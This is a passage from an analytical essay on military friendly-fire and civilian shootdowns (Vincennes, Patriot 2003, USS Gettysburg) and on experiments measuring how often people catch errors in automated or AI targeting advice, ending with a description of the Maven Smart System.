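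The three officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought a captain who relied only on the system's data might not have fired. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft flying towards him as a threat anyway. Crowe is right that the default label meant the airliner was presumed a threat until shown otherwise. But Fogarty also wrote in his report that height is one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm, and this aircraft was climbing steadily. An accurate report of the climb would have given Rogers, who had already held fire once, a reason to do so again.

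#### The measures that should have kept them apart

The crew had the airline timetable, but when the air defence coordinator had a sailor look up the flight, the sailor found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the flight leaving 27 minutes late, partly to a difference in time zones and partly to the darkness in the control room.

A display also showed the air route as a single line, although the route was 37 kilometres wide at that point. The airliner was about 6 kilometres from the centre, well inside the route, but the captain found its distance from the line suspicious.

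The ship sent repeated radio warnings, addressed to an "unidentified" or "Iranian" aircraft on a given course and speed. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to the emergency channel, and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. He proposed quoting the aircraft's Mode 3 code, which a pilot would recognise as his own.

Rogers asked his superiors before firing. The admiral in Bahrain agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the ship's mistaken identification.

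CNA (2018), an American research centre that works for the Navy, lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. That may hold over the open ocean, but in the Gulf in 1988, commercial air routes, 18 in all, covered at least half the navigable water, and more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the Gulf each week.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based American system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 days.

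Early on 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. A British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, queried the aircraft, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

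Two IFF problems kept the battery from identifying the Tornado as friendly. The board thought the aircraft's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which might have served as a backup. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another unit and did not have the wider air picture. The board also noted that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised little on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

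On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in his 2018 book Army of None that batteries had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a missile track appeared, a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only for the crew to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready.

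CNA lists this shootdown among its examples of fallible human judgement. If Scharre's account is correct, the example does not fit well, because nobody at the battery decided to fire at that moment. The human errors were the order and the choice of mode. Taking the launchers off line had seemed a sensible safeguard, but it left a switch that people used for another purpose as the last barrier to firing.

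Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar because his instruments indicated that it was about to engage him. Nobody was hurt.

#### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights in view of so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The board recommended more operator involvement, better displays and software, and a fix for IFF, which had performed poorly.

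The Army improved the software and gave Patriot battalions satellite radio links to the headquarters that identify aircraft. It also asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for years, to examine the human side. He criticised training by rote drill, which teaches an operator the correct button sequence but little about when the software is likely to be wrong. Bode and Watts accept that militaries changed some practices after such failures, but object that nobody reconsidered whether adding more automation was wise.

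### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 local time (late on 21 December GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with names and punishments removed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the investigation.

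The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. A few hours earlier the group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles. The F/A-18F had been refuelling other jets and was about to land on the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected when they saw the interceptor turn towards them, and rescuers recovered them. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet. Its crew accelerated with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed about 30 metres away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

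#### Broken equipment and a new watch

Several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft were working badly that night. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing old information and sometimes not attaching a reply to the right track. The Link 16 data link had been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own set.

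A crew can work around faults like these if it knows about them. But according to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had just changed and the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Seck reports that the crew believed every aircraft had already landed. Someone who believed that, and who assumed a friendly jet would show up as friendly, would conclude that an unknown object flying towards the carrier was a missile.

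The investigation found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer saw "blue tracks" (blue usually marks friendly forces) and that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us." The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

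#### How far the captain was to blame

The investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes their finding that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988, by contrast, Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his team told him.

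Both captains relied on teams that had the wrong picture. The cases differ mainly in how much time each captain had to discover the problem before the shot. After the first report of a descent, Rogers had only about 20 to 30 seconds to discover that the report was wrong. The captain of the Gettysburg had weeks to find out that his IFF and data link were unreliable, and the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problem.

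The cruiser Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack. The U.S. Navy's summary lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that too few people challenged a bad decision. Naval officers told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

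### Are these cases of automation bias?

| Case | Time available | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Deconfliction measure that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes from detection, under 4 for the captain | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, which people had labelled an enemy | A descending F-14 was attacking | Airline timetable, air route display and radio warnings |
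| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | An anti-radiation missile, with no IFF reply | A missile was heading for the battery | IFF and the link to the wider air picture |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Probably seconds once the launchers were ready | A ballistic missile | A missile was coming, and the launchers were only being prepared | Shared air picture and the hold on firing |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two launches about a minute apart | Unknown tracks, with IFF and Link 16 unreliable | All jets had landed, so these were missiles | IFF, Link 16 and the flight plan for returning jets |

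Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast the Army's handling of Patriot, which they see as biased towards the system, with the Navy's handling of Aegis, where a bias towards the human can also cause harm. Their account is more careful than those that cite such incidents together, as people often do, as proof that operators trust machines too much.

One way to test the label is to ask what would have happened if each crew had trusted its equipment more. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would still have fired. A little less trust and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, so this was a clear commission error. But the operators did what they were trained to do and had no other air picture to check, so the excess trust was more the Army's than the crew's.

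If the crew of the Vincennes had trusted their main system more, 290 people might have lived. Automation bias therefore can't be the chief explanation, though one operator's mistake resembled it: he accepted a code from his device without checking where the device was pointing. Algorithm aversion doesn't quite fit either, because the adviser never looked at the correct height and so didn't reject it. He didn't look because colleagues he trusted had already told him something else.

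Confusion over firing modes appears to have caused the shootdown near Karbala. The classification was wrong, but on Scharre's account nobody assessed it and approved a shot, so a sceptical operator would have had no chance to refuse. The remedy is a firing mode that nobody can mistake for another.

The Gettysburg case is only partly one of over-reliance on equipment. The crew took the absence of a friendly symbol as meaningful when the equipment that should have produced the symbol was faulty. They trusted it more than its accuracy warranted, which is close to an omission error. But the new watch had no reason to trust it less, because nobody had told them about the fault. Operators also disregarded evidence from working sources, including people on the radio.

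The general claim therefore fails, because it fits the Tornado case well, the Gettysburg case partly, and the Vincennes case badly. A rule that crews should trust their screens less would have helped the Tornado but made things worse for Flight 655.

### Training, faults and poor communication

Gaps in training contributed to the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg cases, although the crews had some training. The Vincennes had missed two exercises because it deployed early, and one of its air defence officers had not completed his qualification. Yet two months earlier the crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic near an air base in the Philippines. It lacked practice at doing this during a gun battle, with a jammed gun and books sliding off the desks as the ship turned. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live exercises should imitate airliners.

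Equipment faults explain much of the Gettysburg case but very little of the 1988 Vincennes case, where analysts found that Aegis had worked exceptionally well. Poor design contributed more to the Vincennes case, since the device for reading IFF replies didn't follow the aircraft and the large screens couldn't show its height. The Patriot cases involved both equipment faults and poor design. The Tornado's transponder probably broke, and the missile criteria worked as intended but were too broad.

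Poor communication is the only factor that clearly played a part in all four. On the Vincennes, so many people used the main voice circuit that it degraded and the crew had to keep switching to another. One Patriot battery lacked its radios, and another took an order to prepare as a step that led straight to firing. On the Gettysburg, crew members who knew about the IFF fault didn't tell the next watch. In each case, somebody else had information that might have prevented the shot, or could have obtained it with a working link.

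This makes communication the best candidate for a common cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators who reconstruct any busy night second by second will probably find missed calls, misheard reports and someone who knew better. Without similar reconstructions of nights that ended well, nobody can tell how much more often these problems occur before a disaster.

### The shots that crews didn't fire

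Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, and Bode and Watts chose the systems for their detailed case studies because each had been involved in a failure. These cases can show how errors happen, but not how often crews catch them, because they leave out the wrong identifications that crews corrected in time.

Fogarty's report contains some evidence of the missing cases. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. None ended with a shootdown. The day before Flight 655, USS Halsey warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without firing. These figures suggest a good deal of restraint, but a challenge does not mean that the crew had misidentified the aircraft, and most of these crews may never have been close to firing.

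The best comparison with the Vincennes is USS Sides, a frigate about 33 kilometres away that also had Flight 655 on its radar. Its captain heard the Vincennes's mistaken report of an F-14 but still judged the aircraft to be no threat to his ship. He based this on its course, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew had recognised it as a regular airline flight and said they had reported this, although the officer they named did not remember the report. The Sides had an easier task, because nobody was shooting at it and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, its captain reached the right judgement within the same few minutes, using a less capable radar than the Vincennes had.

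Some failures are also overlooked because nobody died. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen reportedly fired two missiles at an American drone in the Red Sea after failing to identify it, and both missiles malfunctioned. The identification error was as serious as the one on the Gettysburg, but it caused no loss and attracted much less attention. A challenge can also endanger an aircraft even if no shot is fired. In June 1988 a British Airways flight obeyed a turn ordered by the American frigate USS Halyburton and nearly collided with another airliner.

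A crew that refused every doubtful shot would never destroy an airliner, but it would eventually lose its own ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had tracked the jet but never fired at it. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision, 14 months later, to fire on Iran Air Flight 655.

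## Experiments on whether people catch automated errors

An experiment can measure how often people catch errors, which an inquiry into a disaster cannot, because the experimenter plants a known number of wrong recommendations and counts how many the participants stop. Several research groups have recently run similar experiments with simulated military decisions, and their results seem at first to contradict one another. Officer cadets seldom accepted bad advice from AI. Students and online volunteers usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts.

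The results conflict partly because research groups measured different things. Few groups report both the share of errors that participants caught and the share of good recommendations they refused.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant judged ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge it.

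Participants gave a first answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed. Cadets gave up a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 out of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent (143 out of 1,592). The paper also gives adjusted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

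The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they are based on fewer trials. The lower rates appear to be based on every easy trial with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The higher rates come from a statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice. Twenty errors in about 258 such trials is 7.8 per cent, and 143 in about 796 is 18.0 per cent. The model's adjustments for age, sex, skill and views of AI change these rates only slightly.

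Neither pair of figures gives the catch rate, because a participant who has already made the same mistake as the AI won't stop it either. In untimed practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If both groups did equally well in the timed rounds, 100 wrong recommendations would have turned out roughly like this:

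| What happened | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer was already wrong | 23 | 48 |
| The first answer was right, but the participant gave it up | 8 | 18 |
| The first answer was right, and the participant kept it | 69 | 34 |

On this estimate, the cadets caught about 69 per cent of the errors, although a reader might infer 96 per cent from their 3.9 per cent error rate. The catch rate may have been lower, since the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones. About 25 points of the 35-point gap between the groups come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and only 10 from their greater reluctance to give up a right answer.

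Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. That may be so, but in their model, which controlled for group, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and the cadets earned a little course credit. Practice scores were so close to chance that some of the civilians may not have been trying.

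Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but they did so nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible in general, but it couldn't help them here because the advisers described as "extensively tested" were wrong as often as the others.

#### Did cadets reject good advice 44 per cent of the time?

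The paper also reports "algorithm aversion" rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and concludes that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates almost certainly include trials in which the participant's first answer agreed with the advice.

The cadets' rate represents 229 trials. The AI's advice was right in about 258 of the 516 trials. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89 per cent of the trials with correct advice, but their first answers were wrong 23 per cent of the time. Most of the 229 must therefore be cases in which a cadet gave the right answer, received matching advice and had nothing to change.

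The number of trials, 516, supports the same conclusion. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524 trials before that filtering, very close to the actual number.

So the 44 per cent figure doesn't show that cadets distrusted good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. This doesn't affect the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, because that finding rests on the trials in which people changed their minds.

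### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) came much closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military's targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

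Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

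The large sample and realistic screen make this important evidence against the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. Legal scholars often assume this, and Shereshevsky is right that these scholars have rarely tested it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, also records suspicion of machines in moral decisions. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

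The reported result measures willingness to approve a strike, which does not show how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are sound and 20 are wrong, and that reviewers approve 70. They caught 90 per cent of the errors if those 70 include 2 wrong recommendations, but only 20 per cent if they include 16.

The comparison with human analysts has a similar limit. The University of Haifa's project web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives the project's key question as whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI or from people. Officers who trust their human colleagues too much could trust AI a little less and still trust it more than its accuracy warrants. A full test for automation bias therefore requires recommendations that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

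The two military studies are therefore compatible, since the West Point cadets could have been cautious about approving strikes, and the Israeli personnel could have missed wrong recommendations while approving fewer strikes overall. At least among experiment participants, the Israeli results rule out the idea that a recommendation becomes more persuasive simply because a computer made it.

### When people can't check the advice

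*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of giving in. The researchers asked 135 people in a laboratory, and then 423 online, to act as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried.

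A robot then agreed or disagreed with participants at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

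These figures include cases where the robot was right by luck, so they are not rates of following wrong advice. But accuracy fell, which shows that the robot's advice did harm overall. Participants changed their decisions to kill about as readily as their identifications.

Whether they were foolish to change their minds depends on what they had reason to believe. Let p be the chance that a participant's own answer is right and q the chance that the robot's is. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the participant is right is

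p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)).

If the participant's own accuracy, p, is 72 per cent and the robot guesses, the participant is still right 72 per cent of the time when the two disagree, and should ignore the robot. If the robot were right 85 per cent of the time, the participant would be right in only 31 per cent of disagreements, and should follow it. In general, it makes sense to follow whichever of the two is more accurate.

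The participants didn't know how accurate they or the robot were. They rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and people in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty, because it said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult in 12 trials, because a robot with 85 per cent accuracy would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times, and the random robot disagreed six times.

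The participants overestimated the robot and had almost no way to find out that they had. The experiment is a good model of an operator who gets a confident label for a blurred picture and never learns how earlier strikes turned out. We can learn much less from it about an operator who can zoom in, ask another analyst or look up the building. The researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

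### Labels that made no difference

In an Australian experiment in August and September 2024, participants could see the evidence for themselves, and the software had no detectable effect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiment, which tested 81 officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a remote gun with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly troops, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadets' orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

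The researchers made 24 clips. A third had correct labels of the kind object-recognition software produces, a third had incorrect labels, and a third had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. Dobos and colleagues also think people prefer what they can see for themselves.

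This result is only partly reassuring. Wrong labels did no measurable harm, but correct labels didn't measurably help either, and the cadets needed help. In the clearer version of the first series, the published estimates imply that about 93 per cent of decisions were right when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the object was a camera. These figures assume the model is an ordinary logit, the usual type for such data. Many cadets apparently shot someone holding a camera. They may have been confident in their eyesight, but it often misled them in those clips.

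The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In that series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error includes an increase of about 50% in the odds of a right decision. The largest estimate came from the blurrier version, where one would expect labels to matter most. Cadets seemed to do worse there without labels, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

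### Does time pressure make people trust software more?

Some experiments support the intuitive view that hurried operators check less and accept more, but others don't. The experiment most similar to a drone operator's job didn't measure this effect.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with AI advice. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report a significant effect on the attack rate only for the type of scenario.

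People felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. People who feel slightly less responsible don't necessarily check less carefully. The paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it when it was, so it doesn't show how often they caught its errors.

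In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in simulated drone images, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the software. In a 2024 experiment described in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants choose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting a program's advice. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants noticed fewer of the program's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

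Researchers have drawn different lessons from the same experiment. In 2022 Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Salatino and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that time pressure harmed performance, with or without an aid, and that people agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when they are short of time. Both could be true if people agreed with many wrong recommendations under both time limits, but with somewhat fewer under the shorter one.

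The most careful recent result comes from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had to be assessed under time pressure. AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led an expert to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger.

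An experiment with only yes-or-no answers would have missed that effect. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, the AI suggests 60 and the final answer is 50, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved, on average, about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In their own experiment, the AI had more influence under time pressure, though the experts' first estimates still counted for slightly more than its suggestions. Something similar could happen when staff estimate how many civilians are in a building. A reviewer who never fully accepts a wrong figure might still move far enough towards it to approve the strike.

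A single rule about time pressure is unlikely to fit all these tasks, because time pressure makes people worse at the task, which gives them a better reason to accept help, but also leaves them less time to check that help. Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, point out that time pressure usually harms visual search and that a decision aid might make up for the loss. People in a hurry might accept more advice when pressing "accept" is the quickest option, and ignore advice when reading it takes longer than looking at the picture.

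*The Perils of Automation Bias*, a newsletter article (Chierici, 2025), gives much higher figures. It says a 2024 study by Dudek and Schulte found that people follow AI into errors 30 to 90 per cent of the time in time-sensitive decisions. A range this wide suggests that the rate depends heavily on conditions. Nobody can use it to predict what an operator would do without knowing which tasks and people produced each end, and it's safer to treat it as unverified.

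### Why the results differ

| Study | Time to decide | Share of advice that was wrong | Could participants check it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 7 or 10 seconds | About half | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice in 8 per cent of the trials that had it, civilians in 18 |
| Shandler and colleagues | No limit in the abstract | No share in the abstract | Partly, when given more detail | Less willing to approve strikes on AI's information |
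| Holbrook and colleagues | No limit | About half, at random | No, only from memory | Reversed 58 and 67 per cent of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Dobos and colleagues | About 20 seconds | Half of the labels | Yes, from the video | Labels had no significant effect |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 seconds | Not reported | Yes, from the scenario | Felt less responsible with AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With and without a limit | Varied by image | Yes, with effort | Gave up a correct assessment in about 7 per cent of cases |

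The best explanation for the differences is that some participants could check the advice and others could not. People who could see the aircraft, the stranger or the tumour cells mostly kept to their own judgement, while people who had only a fading memory to go on mostly deferred to the advice. Holbrook and colleagues found the same pattern within their experiments. In the first, participants who stuck to their answers had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

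Even so, this evidence comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. It would be much stronger if one team had given the same people the same advice and changed only how easily they could check it. The West Point study came close, since its harder rounds hid one of the identifying features, but the researchers left those rounds out of their analysis of wrong advice.

Answering before they see the advice might also help people, because they then have an opinion of their own to defend. Participants did this in the West Point, Holbrook and pathology experiments, yet the results ranged from participants rarely changing their minds to a majority doing so, so answering first can't be enough by itself. These experiments may still overstate how well an operator would do in practice, because someone reviewing targets usually sees the software's box and label first and may never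 form a separate opinion.

High stakes seem to make people more cautious about attacking, without necessarily making them more accurate. The Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This caution would save lives when the software wrongly recommends a strike. It would not help a ship's crew if the software wrongly classified an incoming missile as friendly, because holding fire would then be dangerous.

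Expertise helps more clearly, mainly because skilled people are more likely to know the right answer already. Among the pathologists, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Knowledge of AI has a less consistent effect. In the 2022 survey of 9,000 adults from which Kahn and colleagues took their civilians, people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot. But that knowledge didn't predict errors in the comparison with West Point.

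Workload is the hardest factor to assess, because participants in most of these experiments had only one task. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research mainly linked automation bias to multitasking, although it also appears in single tasks if checking the advice is complicated. The crew of the Vincennes was in a gun battle and had far less attention to spare than a cadet looking at one aircraft.

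### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In the Israeli study, more information removed the gap in approval between recommendations from AI and human sources. A reader commenting on Schneier's post described this information as three pieces of source data for each strike. In their abstract, the researchers describe the result as less aversion and "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

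A higher approval rate with explanations would be an improvement if participants approved more sound strikes without approving more wrong ones. If they also approved more wrong ones, the explanations made the software more persuasive and the review worse. Researchers couldn't tell which happened from the overall approval rate. They would have to attach explanations to recommendations they knew to be wrong.

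*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes non-military experiments in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped them reject wrong answers when reading the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. When the explanation was hard to follow, people were more likely to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

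This suggests that an explanation helps most when it gives a reviewer something to check. An operator can check "The vehicle has a rotating antenna on its roof" by looking at the roof. "Match based on 212 image features" may make the label seem more scientific, but it doesn't help anyone find a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report a similar conclusion from a review of earlier work, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made people verify the output themselves worked better.

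Explanations also take time to read. Tatasciore and Loft tested whether greater transparency about a program's reasoning could offset time pressure. This matters for targeting because an operator with 15 seconds left to abort can't use an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies resembles a long shift. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video. In other research on tiredness, Wohleber (2019) had 131 people carry out surveillance with several simulated drones, and examined how time on task and the reliability of the automation affected their accuracy and how much they depended on it. But even a tiring laboratory session is very different from a week of night watches.

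Errors were also far more common than they would be in a system people would be willing to use. Experimenters plant many errors because they would otherwise see too few. If only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, 236 cadets judging ten aircraft each would encounter about 12 errors in total. But frequent errors may make people more alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors when software is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The catch rates from these experiments may therefore overstate how often people would catch errors in software that is nearly always right.

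Recent experiments mostly concern bad advice, but several of the real failures involved a missing warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure omission errors, but a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues did. They gave people a simulated flying task, some with a reliable but imperfect computer monitor and some without. Those with the monitor missed events it didn't flag, and did worse than those who had to watch the instruments themselves. Targeting staff who expect software to flag stale intelligence are in much the same position.

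No participant faced real consequences either. Holbrook's team reminded people that a mistake could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously, but they knew nobody would die. Real consequences could make operators more careful about civilians, but could also make them quicker to fire if friendly troops were under attack or if superiors had criticised their last refusal to fire. An experiment can't ethically reproduce either situation in full.

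The experiments also planted errors that a careful person had a fair chance of noticing, because the aircraft's wings, the stranger's camera and the tumour cells were on the screen. At Minab, the record that a reviewer would have checked reportedly contained the same mistake as the recommendation. To measure how often people catch such errors, researchers would need to show reviewers a first screen on which everything supports the strike, put the contradicting fact in another file, and count how many reviewers open that file.

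## What volume and speed do to the checks

Each West Point cadet had only ten aircraft to judge. During the war on Iran, American forces struck hundreds of targets a day for weeks, and somebody had to check each one. Even if a tired reviewer caught the same share of errors as a fresh one, more errors would get through because there were more targets. There are also several reasons to expect tired reviewers to catch a smaller share.

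### What Maven does and how much it handles

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the resulting platform now works. The Maven Smart System puts data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box round each possible target. A user checks the label and selects the target, and the software uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer typed questions and look for patterns among thousands of detections.

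In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. Manson, whose reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, said Maven's developers had counted six points where a person took part in a decision that could lead to a strike. Software was replacing the person at three of them, and the person was becoming a supervisor at another. A commander still makes the final decision.

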